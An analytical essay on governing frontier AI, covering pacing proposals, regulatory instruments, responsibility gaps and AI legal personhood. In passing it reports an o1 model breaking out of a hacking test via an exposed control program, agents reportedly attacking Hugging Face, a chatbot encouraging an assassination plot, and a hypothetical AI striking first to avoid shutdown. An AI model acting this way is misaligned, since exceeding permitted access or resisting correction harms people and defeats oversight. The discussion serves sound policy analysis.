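In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

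The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. People in the AI race are well placed to describe its pressures, but they also have an interest in presenting their conduct as forced.

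Competitive pressure can take two forms that call for different remedies. Imagine two equally advanced companies. If each would prefer that both slow down, each needs only good evidence that the other is keeping its word. If one would rather win no matter what the other does, evidence won't help, and somebody has to be able to punish that company.

Amodei believes competition can also reward caution. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top".

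The strongest single piece of evidence for the competition argument comes from Anthropic, which had made caution its selling point but gave up its most demanding promise for a competitive reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promises stronger safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

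Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defended a popular approach to safety in which companies make rough early commitments and keep revising them, much as they revise their products. The weakness of this approach is that the freedom to strengthen commitments as a company learns more also lets it loosen them when they become expensive.

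In September Amodei proposed that every developer of the most capable models give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

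Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding it would not address dangers inside the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He cited his own company's delay of a model, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

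By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also barred any new model that advanced the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay in which Amodei announced the training delay. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google had released four frontier models in about a month. Anthropic had released two earlier in November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

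Zuckerberg therefore has a point. A company can slow down alone, and at least two say they have done so. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The record supports a moderate version of the competition argument, in which a company can delay for weeks on its own but probably not for the years its chief executive thinks would help.

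### The instruments

Supporters of limits have proposed many rules, and some depend on measurements that nobody can yet make.

| Instrument | What a developer would have to do | What somebody would have to measure | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before training or release | Show that the danger is acceptably low | What the system could and would do outside the test | In part |
| Licence | Get permission to train or sell | The same, against a standard of "safe enough" | In part |
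| Computing threshold | Accept duties above a set amount of training computation | Arithmetic operations | Yes |
| Capability threshold | Accept duties once a system has certain abilities | The system's true abilities | In part |
| Red line | Ensure the system never does certain things | Whether it ever would | No |
| Shutdown ability | Keep the power to stop every copy | Whether a capable system would resist or escape | No |
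| Outside evaluators | Open its offices, systems and records | Whether the company follows its own rules | Mostly |
| Halt or treaty | Train nothing above a limit | Chips and data centres, including foreign ones | In part |

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, under Anthropic's June 2026 plan, qualified outsiders would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as the US aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft. In November Amodei proposed extending the agency's power to training and to companies' internal use of their models.

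A test of this kind can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers get a model to break into a network, they know it can. If they fail, they may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They fear companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*. An imperfect test would still stop some dangerous models, as long as nobody treated a pass as proof of safety.

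A licence requirement shifts the burden to the developer, which may not proceed until it has permission. Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that governments should be ready to license the most capable future systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. The licensing body would face the same gaps in measurement as the testers, and would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

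Regulators can use a simpler measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, so the rule can apply before the system exists.

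A computation threshold measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year. That is the cost of using a model rather than training one, but Anthropic also expects dangerous models to need less computation over time. Anthropic would start with the 10²⁵ threshold, apply it only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, and later switch to capability thresholds. Those would target danger more directly, but a developer may not know a model's capabilities until it has trained the model.

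Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed *red lines*, acts that no AI system may commit, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A breach is easy to recognise, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been one. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross these lines, but no one can yet prove this in advance. Russell's supporters can reply that this is a reason not to release the system, as it would be for an aircraft whose maker couldn't show that it would stay in the air.

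An off-switch is simple while a model runs only in its developer's data centre, because staff can cut the power. It fails if the model has copied itself elsewhere or the developer has published the weights. Rules that require an off-switch therefore also need to strictly control where copies can run.

Outside evaluators need less new science. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. Mowshowitz reports that the AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators could find that a company had followed all its rules and still built something dangerous.

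Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors, so that people have time to study it. A regulator can check whether a developer has waited long enough more easily than it can assess how dangerous a model is. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, objected that such waits were too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

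Advocates of a halt would go much further. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 with Bengio and Russell among the signatories, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would need to know before training whether a system would be superintelligent. In practice they would have to rely on something they can count, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments monitor large collections of AI chips.

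A treaty also needs rivals to sign it. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) argues for a pact between the United States and China modelled on disarmament, but predicts that the attempt will probably fail. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he objects mainly because a pause would be hard to enforce or because he thinks the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk.

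### Rules for people who lack control

Limits on AI systems, like liability, bind people. Critics may object that a machine can't obey a regulator, but the limits don't require it to. The developer's duty still depends on what the system is or can do, so a regulator can act before anybody has done anything blameworthy. Engineers can also restrict a system whether or not it obeys. For example, an agent with no connection to a bank's payment system cannot move money, whatever goals it has learned.

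Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. A modern system may combine several models with other software, and its risks depend on the combination and the computing power behind it. A legal definition of a dangerous model also goes out of date quickly, while the list of companies able to build one changes more slowly. Although their proposal regulates the developer, it would still apply before harm occurs.

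A harder objection is that the regulated company may not be able to foresee or control the risk. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined UK and EU rules on online platforms, personal data and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act. They found that regulation generally depends on a company being able to predict the risks of its activity, take measures against them and explain any failure. With an AI agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know about those weaknesses. Microsoft funded the research, which deals mainly with companies that use AI, but the problem of foresight applies to developers too.

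Unforeseeable risks weaken duties of care the most, because these duties require a company to identify risks and take reasonable steps against them. If nobody could have identified a risk, the company may have met its duty even though harm occurs. Reed and colleagues also warn that companies have a perverse incentive not to monitor their agents closely, since monitoring creates evidence of what they knew and a company that does little of it can plead ignorance.

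Duties to achieve an outcome look stronger. When a Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence because the authority had chosen to use the system. But Reed and colleagues think outcome duties weaken in practice, because regulators issue guidance, go easier on companies that follow it, and find it hard to punish an isolated failure severely when even a good safety system can only reduce risk. Russell's red lines would face the same pressure, since a developer that can't predict its system's behaviour can't guarantee that the system will never cross them.

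A ban on an action that people control avoids most of this problem. A company may not know what a model will do after training, but it knows whether it trained a model above the legal limit or gave an agent access to a hospital's network, so it can comply without foresight. Reed and colleagues themselves conclude that companies should use technical means to restrict what an agent can decide, instead of relying on policies for reviewing its decisions afterwards. Legislators then need the foresight instead, because they have to draw the line in the right place. Reed and colleagues judge that the AI Act sets rigid requirements for some uses that don't need them and leaves gaps where nobody had anticipated a risk.

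A ban can coexist with liability. Amodei wants regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone", and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

### What limits would cost

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both leaving AI unregulated and creating a licensing agency like the FDA. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that AI has so many uses that no single body could judge all its risks, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. Hanson also expects the agency's reach to grow, because more companies and countries will be able to build powerful AI as it becomes cheaper. The regulator will have to watch more of them, until it needs something close to a world government. His argument is strongest against permanent limits on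 every system above a fixed level of power. Rules covering only the most powerful systems of the day would spread more slowly, though he thinks they would still spread.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a halt answer that extinction is permanent, while the cures would still be available later. But those cures would come too late for people who died waiting. Which harm is greater depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the halt would last. Hanson points out that "pause" is a misleading word if nobody expects a solution soon.

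Critics on the left and right suspect that the largest companies want to write their own rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and claims that the outside bodies Anthropic wants to empower have financial and personal ties to the company. The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The danger can be real even if the companies are self-interested, and Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt small competitors. The choice of evaluators is a more serious worry, because inspectors offer less protection when the company they inspect helps to choose or fund them.

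Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay, but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

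## Whether anyone is to blame for harm nobody foresaw, and whether an AI system could be

A regulator can stop a company from training a dangerous system without proving that anyone is to blame. The builder-responsibility view depends more on blame, because most people think it unfair to punish someone for harm she could not have foreseen or prevented. Hilbert can trace any current AI system back to human decisions, but a decision can lead to harm without being blameworthy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such harm common. His title is now the usual name for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems to have had the knowledge or control that fair blame requires.

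### The lift that learns

Matthias starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among real alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has the knowledge and control needed to be responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the candle-maker is at fault.

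No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may have proved that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this failure. The lift learns by making errors, so nobody could have removed them all beforehand.

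On his account, programmers lost control in stages. They can find and correct a mistake in a program they wrote out themselves, but they can only test a trained neural network from outside. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date, and an agent that acts out of its maker's sight may do damage long before the maker hears of it.

Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fairly be held responsible for some of what such machines do, so society must either give up the machines or accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for simpler machines.

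Matthias's conclusion is too broad because he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Lack of control can excuse a manufacturer from blame, but strict liability does not depend on blame. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He sets this aside because there may have been no safe alternative to sell. This is the weakest step in his argument when it is applied to frontier models. A 90-floor tower may need adaptive lifts, but an AI developer can postpone a training run or disconnect it from the internet.

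The lift is also an imperfect match for today's AI, because most commercial models stop learning once the developer has fixed their weights and so don't drift as the lift does. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were reportedly still in training, so they may have been learning by trial and error when they did the damage.

### A war crime with nobody to try

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument to reach the opposite practical conclusion. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified the target correctly. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

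Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the army that an autonomous weapon might choose the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. He also compares the programmers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not choose its victims. Sparrow thinks the weapon itself can't be punished, because punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that could move other people to pity, and no foreseeable machine can suffer like that. If engineers built one that could, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would have lost its reason for sending machines. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do.

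Sparrow adds the premise that an army at war owes its enemies at least enough respect to ensure that somebody can answer for each death, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who and why. Using a weapon for which nobody can answer breaks this rule, so he concludes that it is wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the corresponding legal argument that fully autonomous weapons could commit criminal acts for which the law could hold no one responsible. On this reasoning, the responsibility gap is a reason to forbid the machine, which supports the system-limits view.

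An army could require a person to approve every attack. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the rule, because a weapon that waits for a person will lose to one that doesn't. A pilot who approves a target that a computer has identified also depends on the computer's judgment.

Sparrow's case against blaming the commander is less convincing. He admits that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because she accepted that risk when she fired. But he argues that a weapon that chooses its own targets is not merely inaccurate, because its orders influence what it does without determining it. Suppose, though, that tests show the weapon attacks surrendering troops once in every thousand missions, and the officer sends it on 3,000. The chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about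 95%. She can't tell which mission will go wrong, but she can be nearly certain that one will, so she can fairly be blamed for accepting that rate. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that armies can already share responsibility through the chain of command.

### Knowing that something could go wrong

The officer in this example knows the failure rate, whereas an AI developer usually doesn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such ignorance can itself be grounds for blame. If the head of a road safety agency allows a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, he is to blame for allowing it, even though he could not foresee the particular crash. They are less sure about engineers, who have less power over such decisions. That doubt doesn't apply to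 the executives of an AI company, who decide what to train and when to release it.

Taking a known risk isn't always wrong. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) considers a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian although nobody was negligent. Some philosophers think people are responsible for whatever reflects their character, their judgment or their regard for others, whether or not they had control. Even under this broad theory, nobody is responsible for the accident, which was bad luck.

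The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think people should accept some accidents of this kind, just as they already accept that a bridge will occasionally collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. They would likewise accept an autonomous machine if it reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each person involved as small as possible, and failed as rarely as the technology allowed.

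Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know a good deal about why bridges fall, so courts can say what reasonable care for a bridge involves. AI does not yet have an established standard of this kind. They also object to letting technical experts set the standard, and point out that courts in medical cases have become less willing to accept whatever the profession considers reasonable. That trend counts against Sharma's proposal to protect AI engineers who follow their profession's customs.

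The size of the possible harm also affects what care is reasonable. Suppose a developer's own staff put the chance that a training run will kill a million people at one in 10,000. The expected loss is 100 lives. On those figures, a company would be reckless to proceed just to stay a month ahead of a competitor, even if nobody could describe how the deaths would happen. In practice such figures are guesses, and a company can choose an optimistic one.

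### The accident and the kind of accident

Courts don't usually ask whether a careless person foresaw the exact accident. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords ruled in 1963 that the boy could recover damages, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even if an explosion was not.

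Soon afterwards the English Court of Appeal decided a factory case the other way. Someone had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, and the cover reacted with the liquid, which erupted over a worker. The judges thought a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of event, so the worker lost. Both victims suffered burns from a known source of heat. The judges in the two cases differed over how broadly to describe the danger, and Hilbert offers no rule for deciding that.

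AI developers' own publications make the broader description easier to defend. In September 2024 OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model described a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control program that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target and read out the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but wrote that it reflected key elements of power-seeking. After that report, OpenAI could not plausibly claim it was unknown for a model to cheat on a security test by using computers it was not meant to touch. A court that described the break-in at Hugging Face in those terms would find it foreseeable.

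Amodei has published a more specific forecast, that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. If one of Anthropic's systems caused such a takeover, he could hardly call it unforeseeable.

Companies that publish warnings about their systems may therefore face greater legal risk than those that stay silent, which could encourage silence. Courts can limit this effect by asking what a developer *should* have known, since a silent company can read its competitors' warnings. California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

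A very broad warning is less useful to a victim. Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" identifies a danger but no obvious precaution short of not building the system. To prove negligence, the victim must show what a reasonable company would have done differently, and a judge is unlikely to rule that a reasonable company would have closed down. Legislators have to make that decision, which is one reason supporters of limits don't want to leave the gravest risks to lawsuits.

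### Responsibility without fault

A lorry driver who is sober, attentive and within the speed limit isn't to blame if he runs over and kills a child who darts into the road. People would still think badly of him if he drove on and treated the death as none of his business. Kiener (2025) uses a puzzle about such a driver to develop an idea of *strict moral answerability*, which doesn't depend on fault.

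Answerability here means a duty to explain what happened. It can lead to further duties, such as apologising, looking after the injured and preventing it from happening again. On Kiener's account, a person can deliberately take on this responsibility, much as she can take on an obligation by making a promise. Anyone involved in making or using an AI system could take it on before or after the system caused harm.

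The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed a stronger arrangement for armies, in which a senior officer would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. The officer would deserve blame for her own faults even without an agreement, and her agreement can't make it fair to blame her if she wasn't at fault.

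Answerability avoids this problem, but someone who volunteers for it gives up much less. An executive can take "full responsibility" for a disaster and keep his job and his money. Answerability would be more useful as a condition of a licence, because a developer would then have to explain a failure and open its records even if nobody could prove negligence. Survivors of a catastrophe would need that explanation to prevent another.

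### Which gap needs closing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the responsibility gap is really four gaps. The one that concerned Matthias is in *culpability*, or fair blame for wrongdoing. A gap in *moral accountability* arises when a doctor relies on a system whose diagnosis she can't explain to her patient. A gap in *public accountability* arises when a government agency uses a private company's system and can't explain the resulting decisions to citizens. A gap in *active responsibility*, the duty to foresee and prevent harm, arises when engineers and managers consider only the technical benefits of what they build.

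A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A victim can receive compensation under strict liability without any explanation of the harm, and investigators may eventually explain a failure that nobody could have predicted. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour *meaningful human control*, which means designing the machine and the organisation around it so that the system responds to human reasons and people have the knowledge and ability to direct it. They only outline this approach, but they are right to treat active responsibility separately. For catastrophes it is the most important of the four, because blame and explanations come after the harm and prevent it only if people fear them beforehand.

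In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues against closing every responsibility gap, because human morality is often tragic. For example, a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will fail one of them whatever she does. Danaher argues that delegating such choices to machines can have fewer drawbacks than other forms of delegation, but only if people accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

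This might spare the doctor some anguish, although somebody would still have to answer for handing the choice to a machine. The idea helps little with catastrophes, since a company can usually choose not to release a dangerous model. Institutions could also abuse it. A health insurer could call its refusals of care tragic choices and blame the algorithm that made them.

### Many hands, and the nearest pair

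Even before machines could learn, it was often hard to determine who was to blame for the harm they caused. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The software contained errors, the designers had removed hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and the manufacturer at first denied that its machine could have caused the injuries. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society* uses the case to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm, no single contribution is decisive, and each person can truthfully say that others contributed too.

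A court can find a company negligent without deciding which employee was most at fault, which partly solves the problem within a single company. The problem remains serious for anyone who wants to punish individuals, as the signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration do. It also remains when the work is spread over several companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car whose maker buys digital systems from one firm and machine learning from another, and whose software improves with data from thousands of other drivers. One government agency regulates traffic and another licenses the driver. After a crash, all of them may have a reasonable excuse.

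AI agents can involve people in causing harm without their knowledge. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points to RentAHuman, a platform through which AI agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent could pay one person to rent a van, another to photograph a building and a third to collect a parcel, without telling any of them why. If the user gave the agent a lawful goal and the agent went beyond it, everyone involved might lack the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires.

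Krook would make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. His rule looks harsh for the workers, because they know less about the plan than the user and less about the system than the developer, and they are unlikely to have much money to compensate victims.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had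 left them poorly prepared. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish's argument holds even when the operator is partly at fault. The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash was negligent, but she also took blame that the company should have shared. Rules that require a person to approve an AI agent's actions could have the same result. If an agent asks its user to approve 300 steps in an afternoon, the user will probably stop reading them, and the developer can later produce a record of her approving the harmful one. Requiring human approval protects people only if the human has enough time and information to refuse.

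### Blaming the machine

In December 2021 a young man named Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. It then encouraged his plan to kill the Queen, and he was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot couldn't be, because in law AI is software with neither legal personality nor a guilty mind.

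Changing the law would not make a machine a suitable defendant in Sparrow's sense, because it still could not suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. But legal status can serve purposes other than punishment. Companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although nobody thinks they feel pain.

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons". The robots would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have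 no legal personality.

Joanna Bryson, who had argued in 2010 that robots should carry no responsibility, gave the main reply with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) they warned that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liabilities. Suppose a bank registers its trading agent as an electronic person and gives it €50,000. If the agent causes €5 million of damage, the victims recover 1% of their losses and the bank's other money is safe. A government could require the bank to give the agent more capital or insure it, but the bank would then be paying for the protection. Requiring the bank itself to carry insurance would achieve the same thing without making the agent a legal person.

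Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and make their owners or developers responsible for harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on their status. Denying personhood stops a company from shifting liability to its AI system, but it doesn't by itself determine who must pay.

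### Agents without owners

The best argument for giving AI systems some legal status concerns agents with no owner to pay damages. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If this agent, which corresponds to the wolf in the Harvard scholars' comparison, then causes harm, the victims have nobody to sue.

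Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. It could make an AI agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. They cite maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need an address, such as an entry in a public register, so that people could identify it and enforce a judgment against it.

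Alexander and colleagues dispute the comparison. When the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, nobody thought the casks had broken the law. Such a case lets a court decide what happens to property when its owners are absent or unknown. If they are right, the ship is a precedent for seizing an agent's assets but not for making the agent a person. They are open to some forms of AI personhood, since they think treating some advanced future systems as objects would lead courts into contradictions.

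Software is also harder to arrest than a ship, because an agent may have copies in several countries and a dangerous one has little reason to register. Legislators could address part of the problem in advance by requiring every agent to have an identifiable owner and ordering hosting companies to cut off any agent without one.

### Rights as a peace offering, duties without rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend AI rights as a way to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider a capable system whose goals conflict with people's. People will want to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has a reason to strike first. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

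Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, but if only one attacks, it gets 5 and its opponent gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain from trade. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

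Even then, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each side must also trust the other not to attack. The system must want something that people can sell it, and it must be too weak to take what it wants, because a system that could win easily might value victory at more than 7. The proposal therefore offers the least protection against the superintelligent system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Property rights could also help a weaker system gather resources in the meantime.

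In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They worry about agents that would carry out any order, including a crime, for example for a corrupt official whose human subordinates might refuse. They want developers to design agents, especially those that do government work, to refuse instructions that would break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law. Today's models can read and interpret statutes, so engineers would not have to translate each law into code.

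This would help with the puzzle in Chail's case, because a court could find that the agent had broken a rule without finding that it had a guilty mind. It would also give courts a standard for judging the developer, who would have sold an agent that did not follow the law. The agent does not fear prison or fines, so its duty would affect its behaviour only through its design and training. A developer would have to train it to put the law above its user's instructions, and show that it would do so even in situations nobody had tested.

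## How far developers control what they train

Arguments about whether developers control their models often confuse different abilities, such as training a model to put the law above its user's instructions and showing that it will do so. Control includes at least four abilities. Developers can *influence* a model if changes in training change its behaviour, and *predict* it if they know beforehand what those changes will do. They can *verify* it if they can find out how the finished system would behave, including when nobody is checking, and *correct* it if they can remove a fault without creating new ones. Developers may have the first ability without the others, just as a doctor who gives a patient an untried drug influences the patient's health but may be unable to foresee the effect, detect it or undo it.

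### Writing down how a model should behave

A developer's influence is easiest to judge when the developer has said what it wants. OpenAI and Anthropic publish *behaviour specifications*, long documents that describe how they intend their models to act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model through clear rules with guiding it through good judgment. Anthropic says on its website that rules make a model easier to predict and test but can work badly in situations nobody expected. The company therefore explains its reasons at length and keeps a few "hard constraints" for things Claude must never do.

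A specification states what a developer is aiming for without guaranteeing the result. Anthropic says it does not intend the constitution to be a rigid legal document, and neither company's document promises a rate of compliance. Publication still has some force, because the company can't easily claim later that a violation was intended. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report regularly on how well their models comply and to describe the processes meant to ensure this, but warns that pressure to show good results could lead companies to write vaguer specifications. Developers also have to control who can influence the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after someone changed its standing instructions without authorisation.

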